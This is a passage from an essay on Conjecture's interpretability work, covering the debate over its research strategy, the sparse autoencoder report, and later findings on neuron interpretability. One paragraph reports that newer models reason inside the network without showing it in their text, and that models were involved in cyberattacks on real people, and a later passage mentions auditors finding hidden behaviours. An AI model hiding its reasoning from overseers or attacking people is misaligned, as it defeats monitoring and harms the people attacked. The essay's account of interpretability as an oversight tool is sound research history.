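Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave the fullest defence of Conjecture in the comments. He had never worked at Conjecture and had criticisms of his own. As he understood it, the company had been unhappy with the speed and quality of the polytope project and had switched to starting a new sprint about every two weeks, writing up the results as a preliminary report and moving on if they did not look promising. He therefore thought it unfair to measure these reports against conference papers.

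Hobbhahn's broader argument was about hits-based research, which accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. A lab that works this way will usually have little to show at first. If critics punish it for that, he warned, researchers will retreat to small, safe projects, and alignment will become "academia 2.0".

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked how funders were supposed to make decisions on this view, since anyone can claim to be taking a hits-based approach. He wanted Conjecture's defenders to give specific reasons for expecting this team to produce a hit. The critics agreed. They thought $10 million and a staff of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone, and asked Hobbhahn when he would start to expect results.

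Hobbhahn conceded that Conjecture's output had "not been that impressive", but he regarded its decision to iterate faster as positive evidence about its future. He wrote that if he had to decide whether to give $10 million to a team under Shah, he would be betting largely on Shah's ability to find good directions and much less on past results. He likewise believed in the process of ARC's theory team, though he acknowledged that a cynic could say it had produced only some nice framings of problems.

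The critics answered that ARC's theory team had just three members and that its leader, Paul Christiano, had produced useful ideas and practical methods before founding ARC. They knew of no comparable record among Conjecture's key staff. They considered speed useful but "hardly sufficient".

Hobbhahn also thought the output was better than the critics had suggested. He said *Simulators* had helped many people, and some of the later sprints had led independent researchers he knew to change what they worked on, even though each sprint had taken about three people only two weeks. The critics welcomed this but replied that the unsuccessful work had to be counted too. Shah was glad to see Hobbhahn argue for the value of particular pieces of work, as Shah had asked for this kind of argument.

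Suppose that a good lab has a 5 percent chance of a hit in each sprint and a poor one has a 1 percent chance. The good lab would then go eight sprints without a hit about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸), and the poor one about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸). The poor lab is only about 1.4 times as likely to have eight misses in a row, so Hobbhahn was right that a lack of early hits is weak evidence that a lab is poor.

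But a failed sprint also shows how carefully a team works. The critics wrote that rigorous negative results would have excited them, because such results save other researchers from dead ends. Rigour is part of the process Hobbhahn wanted to judge, and outsiders can see it in a lab's publications long before the lab has a major success. Speed, which he emphasised, is a less reliable sign of a good process, because a team can work through many projects quickly without learning much from each.

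The critics had originally advised people against working at Conjecture. Hobbhahn objected that such advice requires an extremely high standard of evidence. Shah replied that people can publicly recommend an organisation with almost no evidence and nobody minds, so warnings should not have to meet a higher standard. Hobbhahn accepted this and came to see the advice as appropriate, though he would have phrased it differently. The critics softened their advice to a general recommendation to prefer most other AI safety organisations.

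## What became of the plans and of the interpretability bet

Leahy and colleagues had promised to publish several interpretability results within about a month of the retrospective, and Conjecture published three within three weeks. The last described the sparse autoencoder, a method that much of the field soon adopted, but by then Conjecture had moved on to a different agenda.

### Two early sprint results

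The first post, on 28 November 2022, was *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of directions. For each pair, the matrix takes the part of its input along one direction, scales it by a fixed number and outputs the result along the other. Conjecture compared these directions in GPT models with the vectors that represent words and word fragments, and found that a direction's closest matches were often related in meaning. The method needs only the weights, so researchers can inspect a layer without running text through it. The post has 200 points on LessWrong, 20 more than the retrospective.

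*Re-Examining LayerNorm* followed on 1 December. It dealt with the normalisation step that Nanda had raised as an objection to the polytope paper. Researchers often overlook this step because engineers introduced it only to stabilise training. In January 2023, Conjecture published *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a collection of unexplained observations that it offered as an example of its new, faster way of working.

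### The sparse autoencoder report

Singular value decomposition and many other standard methods cannot find more directions than a matrix has dimensions. If networks store features in superposition, with more features than dimensions, these methods must miss some. On 13 December, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which tried an older technique called sparse coding. Sparse coding assumes that only a few features are active at once, and looks for a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few entries.

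A sparse autoencoder does this with two layers. The encoder multiplies an activation vector a by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. This gives a list of coefficients c, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. If D is the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, training minimises

‖a − Dc‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|.

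The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, weighted by α. Every direction has length 1, because training could otherwise lengthen the directions and shrink the coefficients to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The example of three features that share two neurons at angles of 120 degrees shows why the penalty is needed. The features' directions add up to zero, so if an activation contains only the first feature, at strength 1, the coefficients (1 + t, t, t) reconstruct it exactly for any t ≥ 0. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, but the coefficients sum to 1 + 3t, so the penalty is smallest at t = 0, the correct answer.

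It was unclear whether this would work in larger cases, because an autoencoder might find a dictionary that rebuilds activations efficiently but has little to do with the real features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and combined a few of them at random strengths for each data point. Some features occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together, as expected in a real network.

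To score a dictionary, they found the learned direction closest to each true feature and averaged the cosines of the angles between the pairs. A perfect dictionary scores 1. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a lower α, it could still rebuild the data well while getting the features wrong. The dictionary could also be up to eight times larger than necessary without much harm, which matters because nobody knows how many features a real network has.

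Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team looked for signs of success that do not depend on knowing them. In the artificial data, some dictionary entries stopped activating once the dictionary was too large or the penalty α too high. Both parts of the loss also stayed flat over the range of α that gave good dictionaries. Finally, dictionaries of different sizes matched one another when they were correct, because there is only one correct set of features and incorrect dictionaries can differ in many ways.

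None of these signs appeared clearly in a real language model, a six-layer transformer the team had trained on Wikipedia. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead entries, the loss had no obvious peak at any dictionary size, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. The lack of dead entries might have meant that the dictionaries were still too small, in which case the model held more than 100,000 features in superposition, about 390 for each of the 256 dimensions of its main activation vector. The team called this evidence "very weak" and listed several other explanations, including noise and insufficient training. But if the figure was right, extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training the model. The team found it increasingly attractive to build models without superposition instead.

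### Sharkey's review and the work that followed

Sharkey listed several regrets in a later review of the report. He had divided the penalty by the number of dictionary entries, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each coefficient. Larger dictionaries therefore needed a larger α, which probably explains at least part of the interaction between dictionary size and α that the report had treated as a complication of the method. He strongly suspected that the language model's autoencoders had been undertrained. He also regretted the figure of 100,000, because many people had read too much into it despite all the warnings.

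The L1 penalty also makes coefficients too small, a fault that Sharkey said he expected and that others had observed. In a simple case worked out by a reader, a feature's true strength is 2 and α is 1, so the autoencoder minimises (2 − x)² + x. The minimum is at x = 1.5, where the loss is 1.75. The correct answer, x = 2, has a loss of 2 even though it has no reconstruction error. In general, the penalty lowers each such coefficient by α/2 and removes any feature whose true strength is below α/2.

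A small follow-up made the language model results look better. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, described work from early 2023 on a tiny model with 64 neurons in the layer they studied. The plots from this model resembled those from the artificial data much more closely than the earlier language model plots had. In June, outside researchers reproduced the artificial-data result and released their code, since Conjecture's was proprietary.

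Two larger projects came out in autumn 2023. The first, released that September, was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). They trained autoencoders on activations from several parts of language models and had another model write and score an explanation of each feature. In the 2023 version, they reported that they could locate the features involved in a given task more precisely than other methods, and that individual features had predictable effects on the output. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used eight billion data points from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and built dictionaries of between 512 and about 131,000 features. Hopes rose quickly, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions one feature that stood for "God" and tens of millions of dollars flowing into the field.

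Sharkey guessed that the report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He thought its use by two teams partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", whose benefits can take a long time to appear. The evidence for this is fairly modest, because Sharkey supervised the project by Huben and colleagues, and Anthropic's researchers described the interim reports as independent investigations prompted by their own earlier paper on superposition. Anthropic might well have reached the same method without Conjecture. Still, the report took far less time than the polytope paper and led to much more. Publishing early also led to the misunderstanding about 100,000 features, but the team could have avoided it by leaving out one number.

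### Cognitive emulation and the departures

The retrospective had kept interpretability in Conjecture's plans, but on 25 February 2023 the company announced cognitive emulation (CoEm) as its new main research direction. It wanted to build bounded systems that reason in ways humans can follow, so that people can predict what a system will be able to do. It considered this far simpler than directly aligning an AGI (an AI with general abilities at or above the human level) and a useful step towards doing so.

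Interpretability researchers try to understand a network that has already been trained, whereas CoEm was supposed to make systems understandable by design. The sparse autoencoder team had moved in a similar direction when they considered building models without superposition. The announcement drew some outside interest. LessWrong's listing shows 195 points and 46 comments for it, along with three posts from the next two months that ask questions about the proposal or respond to it. The anonymous critics of June 2023 said CoEm reminded them of process-based supervision, in which developers train a system on the steps of its work and not only on the results.

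Conjecture's most influential interpretability result was by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, and all three had left by the beginning of June, within six months of publishing it. Sharkey went to Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation. Some interpretability work continued at Conjecture for a while, such as *Input Swap Graphs* in May, which studied what a network's components do by giving them values from a different input.

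### Leahy's case against interpretability

In a talk at MIT in March 2023, which he posted on LessWrong that August, Leahy argued that mechanistic interpretability faces two barriers as a way of making AGI safe, one of them technical. He expected an AGI to learn while it runs, interact with its surroundings, and move large parts of its thinking into them. Someone who studied only the network would then miss much of what determines the AGI's behaviour. They would also need to model the environment and how the system learns.

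The other barrier is political. Leahy thought that most interpretability research would help companies build more capable systems, because institutions have little reason to give up the added capability or submit to monitoring. He called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early, and on balance he considered it more useful to AI companies for "safety-washing" than for reducing the danger.

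These objections differ from the retrospective's complaint that Conjecture's research had not yet given anyone a new affordance. A better result would have resolved that complaint but not the political objection, and by that argument it may even be worse, because it gives companies more to use. The political argument extends the worry about dangerous knowledge that Leahy already had when Conjecture launched, but the technical one goes against the answer he gave Charlie Steiner then about more general systems.

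Most replies on LessWrong concerned the technical argument. One reader thought that moving data in and out of a network would be too slow, so an AGI would be more likely to improve itself than to keep its thinking elsewhere. Leahy strongly disagreed, but said this was a crux and he might be wrong. Another reader objected that a language model's environment is just text, and was told that the argument concerned more general systems. A reader who accepted Leahy's political worry suggested sharing results only within a vetted network of safety groups, but admitted that capabilities companies might recruit its members.

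Recent experience at Anthropic counts against part of Leahy's case. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the newest models do more of their thinking inside the network, without showing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. People who can read only a model's text will therefore miss more, so looking inside the model matters more, even if it is not enough on its own. Lindsey's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Leahy thought companies would neglect this kind of oversight. But Anthropic is examining its own models, and what it learns may still help it build stronger ones.

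### Conjecture after interpretability

Much of what Conjecture published later in 2023 was about policy. In October it proposed an international consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Conjecture kept its research agenda in some form, since it published *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* in December 2024.

Leahy reportedly stopped being Conjecture's chief executive in 2026. He is now US Executive Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, and ControlAI's profile *Connor Leahy* describes him as focused on policy. Under his direction, ControlAI's American branch has briefed more than 100 congressional staff and members of Congress since mid-2025 on the case for a global ban. It is unclear how much research Conjecture still does.

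### How sparse autoencoders held up

The field's enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had cooled by 2025. Sharkey's review had already listed several unsolved problems with the method. Its features were probably too fine-grained and might not match the divisions the network uses, and a list of features does not explain how they interact. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared autoencoders for trained transformers with autoencoders for transformers with random weights, and found broadly similar quality scores. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's features reflect anything the network has learned. Black and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison for polytope boundaries and found that they differed between trained and untrained networks.

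Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how the team then moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help AGI go well, with experiments to measure progress. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts.

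Both teams have thus come to a standard close to Conjecture's affordance test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, similarly defines the field's purpose as understanding networks in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. The survey's roughly thirty contributors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and elsewhere.

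### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and polytopes because they believed single neurons were too muddled to study. In 2026, several groups challenged this belief. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers form as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They used the neurons directly to trace which parts of a model cause a given behaviour.

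The challenge reached a wide audience in October through Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who helped work out InceptionV1's curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things together.

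Cammarata also estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. He explained that many neurons that seem to mix functions grew from a single starting point. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warned that the percentages depend on how one distinguishes one function from two.

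Some researchers were unconvinced by the essay. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

The evidence has become firmer since then. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They acknowledged that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

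Their sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. Within the same limit on error, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The full explanation of a single prediction may therefore keep getting longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

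These findings weaken the polytope paper's case against neurons. Black and colleagues had judged neurons by the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, instead looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" in text about the Gospel writer and also in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Judged by its inputs alone, it would look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

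The paper's case also relied on superposition. If there is less of it than people thought, a network's nonlinear functions have less interference to suppress, and there is less reason to replace neurons or directions with something more complicated. The paper's observations may still be right for the networks Black and colleagues studied. Cammarata found that InceptionV1's original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, and GPT2-small is much older and smaller than the language models in the new studies. One of the paper's concerns also has a parallel in the new work. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's description fits best when the neuron fires strongly, so how strongly a neuron fires still affects how far researchers can trust its description.

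Neurons have also begun to meet the affordance test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them without further training to steer models about as well as trained methods do, and to help an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
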